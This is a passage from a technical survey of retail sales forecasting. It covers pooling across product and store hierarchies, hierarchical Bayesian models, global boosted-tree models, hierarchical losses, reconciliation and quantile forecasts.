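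If all products share exactly the same pattern, the condition reduces to $\sigma_i^2 > \sigma_A^2/m^2$, a rule that Huijing Chen and John Boylan derived in 2007. Even then, pooling doesn't help every product. Suppose nine products have a noise variance of 25 and a tenth has a variance of 1. The right-hand side is 2.26, which is more than the tenth product's variance, so that product should keep its own pattern. Its data still improve the group pattern for the other nine. Pooling also helps less when the same shocks affect the whole group. If the noise in ten equally noisy products is perfectly correlated, the two sides are equal and there is no gain.

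Boylan and colleagues tested group patterns on five years of monthly demand for 218 lighting products, using the last year for testing. They compared the company's own seven product groups with groups from two clustering methods, which put products with similar seasonal patterns together. The table gives the typical squared error relative to individual patterns, so values below 1 favour pooling:

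| Groups | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's product groups | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| K-means clustering | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Average-linkage clustering | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| K-means, but some products keep their own pattern | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The choice of groups made little difference. Average linkage put 209 of the 218 products into one group, which is close to full pooling. Its forecasts one month ahead were as accurate as those using the company's categories. The last row probably overstates the gain from mixing the two approaches, because the researchers appear to have chosen each product's method using the test errors.

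Other tests also favour group patterns, though not for every product. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report in *Generalised Estimators for Seasonal Forecasting by Combining Grouping with Shrinkage Approaches* that Withycombe's method reduced the squared error for 17 of 29 products, and for all six product lines in total. Chen and Boylan (2008), in *Empirical evidence on individual, group and shrinkage seasonal indices*, found group patterns more accurate than individual ones on real demand data. *Comparison of seasonal estimation methods in multi-item short-term forecasting* found that methods combining individual and group estimates had an advantage on retail sales. Combining the estimates in this way is partial pooling applied to seasonal patterns.

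### Hierarchical Bayesian sales models

A hierarchical Bayesian model applies partial pooling to many parameters at once. Each series has its own parameters, such as average sales or the effect of a promotion. The model assumes that these parameters come from a shared distribution, called a prior, and estimates the mean and spread of that distribution from all the series.

Bai and Chu's model for intermittent series estimates how often an item sells separately from how much it sells when it does. The two parts have different shrinkage weights because they have different amounts of data. Suppose an item has 100 days of history but sold on four of them, and each part needs eight observations before the item's own data count as much as the group's. The weight on the item's own data is then 93% for the frequency of sales and 33% for their size.

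Their model also gives less weight to old sales, which makes pooling useful even for products with long histories. If each observation counts 5% less with every period that passes, an item never has the equivalent of more than 20 observations. In this example, the weight on the item's own data can't exceed 71%.

Bai and Chu tested the model on five datasets with over 19,000 series in total. Pooling helped most on the two datasets of monthly demand for spare parts, where removing the shared prior increased the error by 5% and 12% when items had six months of history, but by only about 1% with the full history. They estimate that splitting items into finer groups could improve accuracy by at most 0.6% on four of the datasets, including a sample of 5,000 M5 series. On the M5 sample, giving less weight to old sales helped about ten times as much as finer groups did.

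### Shared parameters and sales that add up

"Hierarchical" has a different meaning here than in "hierarchical forecasting". In a hierarchical model, parameters share a prior, while hierarchical forecasting deals with series that add up, such as store sales and their total. A hierarchical Bayesian model of 30 stores gives 30 forecasts whose sum may differ from a separate forecast of the total.

In June 2026, Nugteren and colleagues combined the two ideas in one model. Let $\mathbf{y}_i$ be the history of series $i$ and $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$ its parameters, and let $\boldsymbol{\varphi}$ describe the shared prior. In simplified form, the model finds the parameter values that are plausible according to

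$$
p(\boldsymbol{\theta}, \boldsymbol{\varphi} \mid \mathbf{y}) \;\propto\;
p(\mathbf{d} \mid \boldsymbol{\theta})
\;\prod_i p(\mathbf{y}_i \mid \boldsymbol{\theta}_i)^{\lambda_i}
\;\; p(\boldsymbol{\varphi})\prod_i p(\boldsymbol{\theta}_i \mid \boldsymbol{\varphi}) .
$$

The last two terms are the shared prior, which follows the sales tree, so the parameter estimates for a state and its regions affect each other. The vector $\mathbf{d}$ contains the gaps between levels, such as the fitted national total minus the sum of the fitted regions. The term $p(\mathbf{d} \mid \boldsymbol{\theta})$ makes large gaps unlikely without forcing them to zero. A weight $\lambda_i$ above one gives series $i$ more influence, which is useful if a decision depends on that level of the tree.

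In simulations, the shared prior improved the RMSSE by 3.8% when each series had 10 observations, by 1.1% with 20 and by 0.2% with 50. Nugteren and colleagues then forecast Australian travel with exponential smoothing, using 96 months of history at a time. The gap in the last column is the average difference between the national forecast and the sum of the regional ones:

| Method | RMSSE, all series | RMSE, country | RMSE, regions | Gap |
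|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.865 | 1,817 | 41.1 | 321 |
| Separate models, then MinT | 0.869 | 1,782 | 41.3 | 0 |
| Shared prior | 0.858 | 1,806 | 40.8 | 286 |
| Shared prior, then MinT | 0.860 | 1,782 | 40.9 | 0 |
| Shared prior, strong penalty on gaps | 0.858 | 1,884 | 40.7 | 68 |
| Shared prior, strong penalty, extra weight on the total | 0.857 | 1,764 | 40.7 | 235 |

The researchers conclude that the shared prior transfers information better than MinT. The table supports this for the regions, but the differences are only about 1%. Penalizing the gaps made the national forecast worse. Putting extra weight on the total made that forecast the most accurate in the table, but most of the original gap returned.

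The test also pooled very little, since only the two parameters that control how fast the level and the seasonal pattern change had a shared prior. Each series kept its own starting level and seasonal pattern because regions differ so much in size. The study therefore doesn't test pooled seasonal patterns, which have the longest track record in retail. Computation is another obstacle, because fitting 445 series took up to four hours for each forecast date, and the M5 has 96 times as many series.

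### One model for every series

A global model uses the same function for all series. For a simple linear model, this is nearly full pooling. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025), a study of electricity demand, likens the result to averaging the parameters of many local models. But if the analyst adds an indicator for each series and lets every effect depend on it, the global linear model becomes a set of local ones, as Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out.

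Flexible global models can fall between these extremes. If the inputs include a store's identity and recent sales, the model can treat stores alike where data are scarce and differently where there is enough evidence. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes the winner's approach to VN2, a retail forecasting and ordering contest. The winner used one such model for products with very different sales patterns, with inputs that included past sales, seasonal terms, and store and product identifiers.

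Montero-Manso and Hyndman's proof that a global model can match any set of local forecasts doesn't show that it will forecast better. For that, they compare how badly each approach can overfit. Let $E_{\text{in}}$ be the average error on past data and $E_{\text{out}}$ the expected error on new data, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$
E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log C + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}} .
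$$

$K$ is the number of series, $N$ is the effective number of observations in each and $C$ is the number of functions that the method can choose from. If a local method chooses among three functions for each series, $C$ is $3^K$. Each new series adds data but also another choice, so the square root hardly shrinks. A global method chooses one function for all the series, so its $C$ stays the same as series are added.

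Suppose a retailer has 1,000 products with 100 effective observations each, and $\delta = 0.05$. The square root is about 0.19 for a local method that chooses among 1,000 functions per product, and about 0.009 for a global method that chooses among a million functions. The two values would be equal if the global method chose among $1{,}000^{1{,}000}$ functions. A global model can therefore be far more complex than any one local model and still be less complex than all the local models combined.

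The researchers' experiments are mostly consistent with this. On 617 monthly series from the M1 competition, a global linear model using the last 25 values beat all the local benchmarks. It had 25 parameters, while automatic ARIMA needed about 1,600. The researchers also split the monthly series from the M4 competition into ten random groups and fitted a global model to each. This was more accurate than fitting one model to all the series, even though random grouping doesn't make the series in a group more alike. A single linear model was apparently too simple for so many series, and using ten added flexibility.

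Their retail evidence comes from 115,704 weekly product series from the grocer Dominick's. Even global models that used very few past values beat the local ones by a wide margin. Using more past values didn't help, although in theory it should have, and the researchers have no good explanation for this.

### What the argument assumes

The bound doesn't require the series to be similar, but it assumes they are independent. Independence is a poor assumption for retail, where a heatwave or payday affects all stores at once. A thousand stores that move together provide much less information than a thousand independent ones, so the example overstates the advantage. Montero-Manso and Hyndman acknowledge that the guarantee fails when the series are strongly dependent.

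The bound also applies to the average error over all series. For any one series, a local method with the same set of functions has a better worst-case bound, because it doesn't have to fit the other series too. A better bound doesn't guarantee a lower actual error, however, and the researchers call the comparison a heuristic.

A further condition is that the global model fits past data as well as the local models do. Critics object that a single function can't do this for varied series unless it is much more complex. Montero-Manso and Hyndman agree that it needs more complexity, and reply that it can afford it. They tested this on all 100,000 M4 series together, which range from hourly to yearly data on unrelated subjects. Each global model used the last 12 values to forecast one step ahead:

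| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| Local ARIMA | 0.762 |
| Local exponential smoothing | 0.764 |
| Global linear model | 0.928 |
| Separate linear models for hourly, daily and other frequencies | 0.856 |
| Global neural network | 0.815 |
| Separate neural networks for each frequency | 0.763 |
| Global neural network with extra information on each series | 0.760 |

The simple global models clearly performed worse. The global approach beat ARIMA only when it used a more flexible model and information about how the series differ, and then by just 0.3%. The theory therefore justifies trying a global model on unrelated series, but accuracy still depends on the model and its inputs.

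### When pooling hurts

Partial pooling makes estimates worse for unusual stores. In the promotion example, the pooled estimate has a larger expected squared error than the store's own average if the store's true uplift differs from the chain's 1.3 by more than 0.35. If true uplifts follow a normal distribution, this applies to about one store in 70. But those may be the stores a manager cares about most, such as a flagship store with unusual customers.

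The formula works less well when stores fall into distinct types. Suppose half the stores have a true uplift of 1.1 and half 1.5. No store has the average uplift of 1.3, and after two promotions the pooled estimate for a store in the higher group is 1.37 on average. Pooling within each group would fix this, but a store placed in the wrong group would get a worse estimate than if all stores were pooled. Stores within each group look alike, so the estimated $\tau^2$ is small and the formula gives nearly all the weight to the wrong group's average.

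A new product has no sales, so $n$ and the weight on its own data are zero, and its forecast depends entirely on the group average. That average may be too high, because retailers tend to drop products that sell badly, and the average then covers only the products they kept. Unlike full pooling, partial pooling corrects this error as the product's sales accumulate.

A company's categories may also be the wrong groups for forecasting. Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues (2025), in *Automobile demand forecasting*, studied monthly demand at a German premium carmaker. They chose which series to train together by comparing errors on validation data, plus a penalty for complexity, and found that pooling strictly by the company's hierarchy was not the best choice. Demand can move together in distant markets with similar economic conditions or marketing campaigns. In the lighting study, by contrast,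 the company's groups did about as well as the statistical ones.

How much pooling helps also depends on how much information each series contains. *Comparing local and global forecasting models on highly intermittent time series* (Mścisz, 2026) describes a study of 3,300 products at a Greek retailer, most of which sold regularly, where local tree models beat global ones. In Mścisz's own test on 1,200 products from a label manufacturer, where 91% of the weekly figures were zero, a global boosted-tree model had a weighted RMSSE of 0.259, compared with 0.362 for local versions of the same model. However, always forecasting zero did better, at 0.247. The global model beat the zero forecast only on total demand over 13 weeks, which matters more to a factory planning production than the exact week of each order.

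## How boosted trees use the hierarchy

Boosted trees are the most common global models in retail forecasting. The hierarchy can affect their forecasts through the inputs, the choice of series used to train each model, the training loss, and corrections to the finished forecasts.

Researchers have tested the training set, the loss and reconciliation in controlled comparisons that change one of these and leave the rest alone. There is much less evidence on inputs. One study removes the product identifier, but the reputation of averages over stores and departments comes mostly from contest entries that differed in many other ways.

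### Boosting on a sales table

The training data is a table with one row per product, store and day. Each row lists what the retailer would have known in advance, such as recent sales, the price and the day of the week, along with the number of units sold that day. Boosting starts with the same forecast for every row. Each new tree sorts the rows into groups, called leaves, by yes-or-no conditions on the inputs, and adds a correction for each leaf to the forecasts of the rows in it.

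The corrections come from the loss, which measures how bad a forecast is. März and Rasul (2024), in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees*, give the formulas that XGBoost, LightGBM and similar programs use. For row $i$, let $g_i$ be the first derivative of the loss with respect to the forecast (the gradient) and $h_i$ the second derivative. With sums $G_j$ and $H_j$ over the rows in leaf $j$, the leaf value and the gain from splitting a group into left and right parts are

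$$
w_j = -\frac{G_j}{H_j + \lambda},
\qquad
\text{gain} \propto \frac{G_L^2}{H_L+\lambda} + \frac{G_R^2}{H_R+\lambda} - \frac{(G_L+G_R)^2}{H_L+H_R+\lambda} .
$$

The program tries many splits and keeps the one with the largest gain. With squared-error loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y}-y)^2$, the gradient is the forecast minus actual sales and the second derivative is 1.

Suppose four rows have sales of 0, 1, 4 and 7 units, and the current forecast is 3 for each. The gradients are 3, 2, −1 and −4. If a split on "sold more than two a day over the past month" separates the first two rows from the last two, the gain with $\lambda = 0$ is $25/2 + 25/2 = 25$. A split on "weekend" that pairs 0 with 4 and 1 with 7 has a gain of only 4. The program chooses the split on past sales, and the leaf values are −2.5 and 2.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the forecasts become 2.75 and 3.25, and the next tree fits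 the remaining errors.

The penalty $\lambda$ produces a form of partial pooling. With squared error, a leaf with $n$ rows corrects the forecast by the average error times $n/(n+\lambda)$. This factor has the same form as the weight on a store's own data in the shrinkage formula. A leaf that isolates a few rows from one product therefore changes their forecasts only slightly from those the broader splits produced.

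### Identifiers and averages as inputs

A row for a tin of soup in a Texas store might look like this:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Product, department, category | Tomato soup, Foods 1, Foods |
| Store, state | Texas 2, Texas |
| Day of the week | Saturday |
| Price, and change since last week | $1.28, −10% |
| Purchases with food benefits allowed | Yes |
| Average daily sales over the past 28 days: | |
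| – this product in this store | 0.9 |
| – this product, per store across the chain | 1.3 |
| – this department in this store, per product | 1.6 |
| – all products in this store, per product | 1.2 |
| **Units sold (to be predicted)** | **2** |

The averages in the last four inputs summarize different parts of the hierarchy. They let a tree pool series that behave alike, even if they are far apart in the company's product hierarchy. Splitting on a product's average daily sales in a store might group a thousand series that sell between 0.8 and 1.2 units a day, including soups, batteries and toys. Another split can then separate Saturdays from other days. One series has too few Saturdays in a year to reveal a 20% uplift, but the group has 52,000, enough to make the pattern clear even though shared shocks mean the series aren't independent.

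The averages also help when a series' own history is misleading. If the soup was out of stock at one store for three weeks, its average there is close to zero, but its chain-wide average is still 1.3. A tree can treat a low store average differently depending on whether the chain-wide average is also low.

By contrast, a split on the product identifier picks out specific products, so it can capture behaviour that none of the other inputs explain, but it can't apply to products outside the training data. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, kept a fifth of the products out of training, then used the models to forecast those products from their recent sales. LightGBM's scaled error was up to 0.311 higher than when trained on all products, and its forecasts were as low as two thirds of actual sales. Without the product identifier, the error increased by at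 most 0.061. The kept-out products had sales histories, so the test doesn't cover products on their first day.

In *Forecasting with trees*, Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021) report that leading M5 entries used past sales averaged over time or over the product hierarchy. They call these inputs mostly standard and don't measure what each one adds, so it is unclear how much a department average improves a forecast that already uses the product's own average.

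### How future data leaks in

Inputs that summarize other series can easily include information the model won't have when it makes real forecasts. The soup's chain-wide sales on a Saturday would be an excellent predictor of its sales in one store that day, since a heatwave or an advertising campaign affects all stores. But nobody knows that figure on Friday, so a model trained with it would look very accurate on past data and forecast poorly in use.

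Less obvious leaks come from averages over the whole dataset. If an analyst divides each product's sales by its average over five years, a row from the second year contains information about the next three. Januschowski and colleagues warn against this kind of scaling, and against leaks between the training and validation periods.

Recent averages are also a problem for forecasts several weeks ahead. Yesterday's sales are available for tomorrow's forecast but not for the forecast four weeks from now. Analysts deal with this in several ways:

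- They can use only sales that are at least 28 days old for a 28-day forecast, which ignores the most recent data.
- They can train a separate model for each day or week ahead.
- They can forecast one day at a time and use each forecast as if it were actual sales when forecasting the next day. This is called recursive forecasting, and errors can build up over the period.

Department averages need particular care in recursive forecasting, because the analyst has to forecast every product in the department before calculating the average used as the next day's input. An error shared by those products then feeds into all of their later forecasts.

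### Which series should train each model

*Local vs. Global Models for Hierarchical Forecasting* (Zhao and Abolghasemi, 2024) compared three ways of training LightGBM on the M5 data. Each of the 3,049 products had 14 sales series, made up of the chain total, three state totals and ten store series. The study trained one model per series, one per product on its 14 series, or a single model on all 42,686 series. All the models used the Tweedie loss, covered below, and the same range of settings. Their inputs were the most recent 61 days of sales.

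The table shows the MASE (lower is better) on the last 28 days. One row gives the results of adding up the store forecasts from the per-product models.

| Training set | Models | Product total | Product by state | Product by store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per series | 42,686 | 1.330 | 0.968 | 0.865 |
| One model per product | 3,049 | 1.160 | 0.812 | 0.824 |
| One model per product, store forecasts added up | 3,049 | 0.869 | 0.809 | 0.824 |
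| One model for everything | 1 | 0.773 | 0.806 | 0.907 |

The single model was the best of the three for product totals and the worst for products in individual stores, where the per-product models did best. Zhao and Abolghasemi observe that the single model seems sensitive to relatively large values. One reason is probably that errors on chain totals are larger in units and still count for more under the Tweedie loss. Another is that the model had no product or store identifiers. Without them, two sparse series with similar recent sales get nearly the same forecast, even if one is a seasonal product about to sell out and the other sells steadily all year.

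The per-product models had the opposite problem. Only 1,880 of the roughly 26,000 rows in each model's training set came from the product's total, which is also the largest of the 14 series. If the total rises above its past range, the training set has no rows at that level. The single model's training set has rows in that range from better-selling products.

In this test, adding up the store forecasts reduced the per-product models' error on the total from 1.160 to 0.869, with no loss of accuracy at store level. This reduction is three quarters of the improvement from switching to the single model, which pools data more widely. With one model per series, however, adding up the forecasts raised the error on the total to 1.519.

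The test is limited to a single 28-day window and to past sales as inputs. A retailer's single model would normally include prices, holidays and identifiers, which could remove much of its disadvantage at store level. MASE also favours forecasts below the mean for sparse series, so part of the store-level gap may come from how high each model's forecasts were. At the two higher levels, the global models were only marginally better than the local ones in statistical tests, although the average errors differed greatly. A minority of products with very large errors probably accounts for much of that gap.

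### Shared splits and local leaf values

In *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting*, Wellens, Udenio and Boute ran a more controlled comparison. They replaced the ten store models in the M5 winner's method with three state models, keeping the same inputs and settings. They also randomly sampled each state's data so that a state model had no more rows than an average store model. This removes the extra data that usually gives pooling its advantage, so the comparison tests only whether data from neighbouring stores is as useful as a store's own.

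The state models' weighted RMSSE was about 5% worse than the store models' on average over five random seeds, and it was worse at every level of the hierarchy, by up to 10%. Store identifiers were left out of the state models' inputs because they would be constant in a model for one store, so the state models could distinguish stores in the same state only by their sales histories and other inputs.

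Wellens and colleagues then kept the splits of each state model and recalculated only the leaf values, using a year of data from each store. The adjusted models matched the overall accuracy of the original store models and took about 25% less time to train. They were up to 4.8% more accurate at the higher levels and at most 1% less accurate at the detailed ones. In tests on four earlier periods, using only the new leaf values had worked better than taking weighted averages of the old and new ones.

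This suggests that stores in a state differ mainly in how much they sell under given conditions, and much less in which conditions matter. A split on Saturdays or on a price cut works for all of them, but the size of the effect varies by store. A retailer could use the same approach for a new store, although one with only a few weeks of sales would probably need to keep some weight on the state's leaf values.

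The best training set depends on the inputs, the amount of data and the hierarchy level that matters, so many forecasters use several. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) describes how the M5 winner averaged models trained for each store, each store-category pair and each store-department pair.

### The Tweedie loss

Squared error works poorly on a table that mixes high-volume products like bread with low-volume ones like light bulbs. A ten-unit error on bread affects a leaf's value ten times as much as a one-unit error on light bulbs, even if both errors are typical for those products. Each leaf also adds the same number of units to the forecast of every row in it, so a Saturday leaf that adds five units might be right for bread but far too many for light bulbs.

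Many M5 entrants used the Tweedie loss instead. It comes from a family of distributions that have a lump of probability at exactly zero and a continuous spread above it, and whose variance is proportional to the mean raised to a power $p$ between 1 and 2. Let $\mu$ be the forecast and $f = \log\mu$ the sum of the leaf values. Then

$$
L = -\frac{y\,\mu^{1-p}}{1-p} + \frac{\mu^{2-p}}{2-p},
\qquad
\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = \frac{\mu - y}{\mu^{\,p-1}} .
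$$

The gradient is the error divided by a power of the forecast. With $p = 1.5$, the divisor is the square root of the forecast, so a forecast of 100 that is ten units too high has the same gradient as a forecast of 1 that is one unit too high. The leaf values add up to the logarithm of the forecast, so forecasts can't be negative, and each leaf multiplies the forecast instead of adding to it. A leaf value of 0.18 raises a forecast of 50 loaves to about 60 and a forecast of 1 light bulb to about 1.2, so products with very different sales volumes can share one Saturday effect.

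Like squared error, the Tweedie loss is lowest on average when the forecast equals the mean, so it doesn't push forecasts for sparse series toward zero. However, it can leave a bias in the totals. Suppose a leaf contains one row with a forecast of 1 that is one unit too high, and another with a forecast of 100 that is ten units too low. With $p = 1.5$ the gradients cancel, so training doesn't change the leaf value, even though the two forecasts together are nine units too low. A bottom-level model can have many such leaves, and their errors accumulate when the forecasts are summed.

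### A loss that covers every level

Sprangers, Wadman and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale*, tackle this by including the totals in the loss. The model forecasts only the bottom level, but training measures the error of every sum in the hierarchy. For one day, with bottom-level forecasts $\hat{\mathbf{b}}$ and their sums $\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{S}\hat{\mathbf{b}}$, the loss is

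$$
L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(\tilde{y}_i - y_i)^2}{l\,n_i},
$$

where $l$ is the number of levels and $n_i$ is the number of bottom-level series in sum $i$. Without this division, the gradients would grow with the size of the hierarchy and make training unstable.

Boosting needs the derivatives for each bottom-level forecast $\hat{b}_j$. The forecast for sum $i$ changes one for one with $\hat{b}_j$ if the sum contains series $j$, and otherwise doesn't change. By the chain rule,

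$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{b}_j} = \sum_i S_{ij}\,\frac{\tilde{y}_i - y_i}{l\,n_i},
\qquad
\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \hat{b}_j^2} = \sum_i \frac{S_{ij}}{l\,n_i} .
$$

Dividing the error of a sum by $n_i$, the number of series in it, gives the average error of those series. The gradient for a tin of soup in one store is therefore the mean error of the group that contains it at each level, averaged over all levels. These groups are the series itself, that soup across the state, the store's Foods department, and so on up to the whole company.

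For a company with two stores and errors $e_A$ and $e_B$, there are two levels, and the gradient for store A is

$$
\frac{1}{2}e_A + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{e_A + e_B}{2} = \frac{3}{4}e_A + \frac{1}{4}e_B .
$$

If the forecasts for stores A and B are both two units too high, the gradient is 2 for each store, the same as with squared error. If A is two units too high and B is two units too low, the gradients are 1 and −1, half as large as with squared error. The second derivative is 3/4 in both cases. If each store has its own leaf, the correction to each forecast, before the learning rate is applied, is 2.67 units when the stores share the error and 1.33 units when their errors cancel. With the M5's twelve levels, an error that all series share gets roughly eight times the correction of an equal error in one series. A small learning rate keeps the larger corrections from overshooting.

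Perfect bottom-level forecasts would minimize both this loss and squared error. When a model can't remove every error, the hierarchical loss puts more weight than squared error does on errors that would add up when forecasts are summed to higher levels.

The calculation would be too slow with a full summing matrix, but more than 99.9% of the M5 matrix is zeros. Training on all M5 stores took 318 seconds with only the nonzero entries, 1,185 seconds with the full matrix, and 173 seconds with ordinary squared error.

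### Results on the M5 and at bol

Sprangers and colleagues compared the losses using the same inputs, tuned the settings separately for each method, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They used LightGBM to forecast one day ahead and applied it recursively for 28 days. The table gives the root mean squared error relative to that of a bottom-level model trained and tuned with squared error.

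| Method | Product by store | Departments | Company total | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hierarchical loss | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Tweedie loss, tuned on squared error | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Tweedie loss, tuned on Tweedie loss | 1.17 | 2.72 | 2.71 | 2.38 |
| Separate model for each level | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.60 | 1.35 |
| Separate models, reconciled by error variance | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.12 |

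The hierarchical loss reduced the error for departments and the company total by over 10%, but made no difference for products in individual stores. A retailer that uses forecasts only to fill shelves would therefore gain nothing here, but one that also plans warehouse work or budgets would gain a good deal. The all-series column measures errors in units, and by the study's figures, the 154 series that aren't for individual products account for about 97% of the squared error it is calculated from. The hierarchical and Tweedie losses had almost equal mean absolute error over all series, about 5% lower than the squared-error loss.

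The measure used for tuning mattered more than the training loss. When the Tweedie loss was also used to choose the settings, the error rose by 17% for individual products and by 171% for the company total. Because the increase was so much larger for the total, the cause is probably a bias that many products share. Such a bias may also explain why summing the untuned LightGBM forecasts in Nixtla's M5 test gave such inaccurate department forecasts, which reconciliation greatly improved. In this study, by contrast, a tuned bottom-level model was more accurate than all the reconciled alternatives.

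Further experiments suggest that the gain comes from the real hierarchy. Compared with training on squared error alone, using randomly chosen groups raised the error by 5%, while using the true groups lowered it by 13%. But adding sums over weeks, months and years to the loss raised the error by 33% over the same baseline. Nearly all of the improvement from the product and store hierarchy came in the last two weeks of the forecast. This would make sense if recursive forecasts drift in the same direction for many products and the loss limits that drift.

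The test used only one 28-day period, so the ten random seeds don't show how the results would vary between periods. The inputs included no averages over other series in the department or store. If a model already has such averages, the hierarchical loss may help less.

The researchers then tested the loss on past data from bol, a Dutch online retailer that forecasts weekly sales of about five million items for the next twelve weeks. The hierarchy had four levels: items, about 70 product groups, about 6,000 seasonality groups and the total. Compared with the company's existing Tweedie loss, the hierarchical loss reduced the root mean squared error by 1–2% and the mean absolute error by about 10% at item level. For groups of items, it usually reduced both measures by 4–7%. For items that sold more than 100 units a week, the Tweedie loss did better, often by up to 5%.

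Much of the gain at bol may have little to do with the hierarchy, because ordinary squared error also beat the Tweedie loss at most horizons. Sprangers and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of levels, since the hierarchical loss equals squared error when there is only one level.

### Correcting the finished forecasts

An analyst can also leave the model alone and adjust its forecasts afterwards with reconciliation formulas. In the controlled comparisons for boosted trees above, reconciling separate models for each M5 level cut their error relative to squared error from 1.35 to 1.12. Adding up the forecasts of one bottom-level model was more accurate, and that model trained in about three minutes, compared with ten hours for the separate models.

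Zhao and Abolghasemi also tested reconciliation, using a version of MinT that assumes error variances proportional to the number of stores in each sum. Reconciliation reduced the per-product models' error on the product total from 1.160 to 0.918, a smaller improvement than adding up the store forecasts gave. With one model per series, it made the forecasts worse at all three levels. With one model for everything, it left the total unchanged and reduced the product-store error slightly, from 0.907 to 0.897.

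Januschowski and colleagues had expected the M5 to produce new ways of handling hierarchies, but found that the winners mostly ignored the research on the subject. One participant argued that other problems were more urgent, such as empty shelves that look like days without demand and products that disappear from the data because they sold badly.

Some teams instead corrected systematic errors by hand, for example by multiplying all forecasts by a constant. Januschowski and colleagues see the need for such corrections as a sign that the model is flawed, but say the corrections are surprisingly hard to beat in practice. Contest results alone can't show whether a correction was sound or lucky, because a team applies it to one set of forecasts for one period.

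### Trends that trees cannot extend

A shared shortfall is likely when sales are growing, because a standard tree returns the same value for every row in a leaf. Suppose the date is an input and a store's sales, rising by 10 units a month, have just reached 200. All future months fall into the same leaf as the latest ones, so the forecast stays near 200 however far ahead it goes. Adding recent sales as an input doesn't solve this, because if the highest past value was 200, an input of 210 falls into the same leaf as 200.

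The problem is usually smaller for individual products. A soup's record of three units a day is well within the range of other products in the table, so a global model has leaves for it. The problem is worst for the largest series, because the table has no larger ones to learn from. This is another argument for forecasting the bottom level and adding up the results, as long as the forecasts aren't all slightly low for the same reason.

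Analysts can remove each series' trend and seasonality before boosting, then add them back to the forecasts. März and Rasul point out that this requires a separate model for each series, which is hard to maintain for thousands of products and doesn't share information about the trend across series. It also works poorly when the trend is unclear, as it is for most products in individual stores.

Other methods change what a leaf contains. LightGBM's `linear_tree` option fits a linear formula in each leaf instead of a constant, and *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* includes this variant in its M5 experiments. *SETAR-Tree* (Godahewa, Webb and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tree designed specifically for forecasting. Each split compares one past value with a threshold, and each leaf contains a regression of sales on past sales, fitted to all the series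 that reach it. A leaf with the formula "1.05 times last month's sales" can forecast 210 after a month with sales of 200, and 220.5 after a month with sales of 210. The tree stops splitting when a statistical test indicates that a single linear formula is good enough. Godahewa and colleagues report significantly better accuracy than standard tree methods on eight public datasets.

März and Rasul's Hyper-Trees go further, using boosted trees to set the parameters of a time series model. In the simplest version, the forecast for store $i$ is

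$$
\hat{y}_{i,t} = \theta_1(\mathbf{x}_{i,t})\,y_{i,t-1} + \dots + \theta_p(\mathbf{x}_{i,t})\,y_{i,t-p},
$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{i,t}$ contains inputs such as the store type, region, month and promotions. The trees return the values of $\theta$, and past sales enter only through the formula. With squared error, the gradient for $\theta_1$ is the forecast error times $y_{i,t-1}$, and the second derivative is $y_{i,t-1}^2$. Suppose a store sold 200 units last month, $\theta_1$ is 1 and actual sales are 210. The gradient is $-10 \times 200 = -2{,}000$ and the second derivative is 40,000, so the full correction is 0.05. The new value of 1.05 continues the growth into months beyond anything in the training data, and stores with similar inputs share it.

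Growing a separate tree for each parameter is slow when the formula uses many past values, so a variant called Hyper-TreeNet uses trees to produce a single number per row. A small neural network then converts that number into all the parameters.

The table shows errors relative to automatic exponential smoothing, so a value below 1 means a lower error than that method. LightGBM's inputs included past sales, and all the models used mostly default settings.

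| Dataset | LightGBM | Hyper-Tree | Hyper-TreeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian retail turnover, monthly | 1.681 | 1.272 | 1.061 |
| M5 departments within stores, daily | 1.054 | 1.110 | 0.990 |
| Rossmann drugstores, daily | 0.346 | 0.353 | 0.387 |

Hyper-Trees helped most on monthly retail turnover, where trends matter more than in a few weeks of daily sales. On the M5 data, only the version with a neural network beat LightGBM, and on data from the German drugstore chain Rossmann, ordinary LightGBM was more accurate than both versions. März and Rasul summed the M5 data into 70 store-department series to avoid the many zeros in the product data, so the results don't show whether Hyper-Trees would work for individual products.

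## Forecasting ranges that agree across levels

The methods so far produce one number per series, usually its expected sales. A store that stocks exactly its expected sales will run out on about half of all days if sales vary symmetrically. To decide how much to stock, a retailer needs a quantile, the level that sales stay at or below with a given probability.

The right probability depends on costs. Suppose each missed sale costs $c_u$ and each leftover unit costs $c_o$. Another unit is worth stocking as long as the chance of selling it times $c_u$ exceeds the chance of not selling it times $c_o$. This balances at the quantile

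$$
\alpha = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o} .
$$

If a missed sale costs four times as much as a leftover unit, the retailer should stock the 80% quantile of forecast demand. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, applied this cost ratio to quarterly forecasts of travel to 76 Australian regions, treating trips as if they were stock. Using the 80% quantile cost 36% less on average than using the mean forecast, although its squared error was 14% higher.

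### Why quantiles do not add up

Suppose daily demand at each of two stores follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The 95% quantile for each store is $10 + 1.645 \times 3 = 14.9$ units, and these quantiles add up to 29.9. If demand is independent between the stores, the total has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} = 4.24$, so its 95% quantile is 27.0. A warehouse that stocked 29.9 units for both stores would cover demand on 99% of days rather than 95%.

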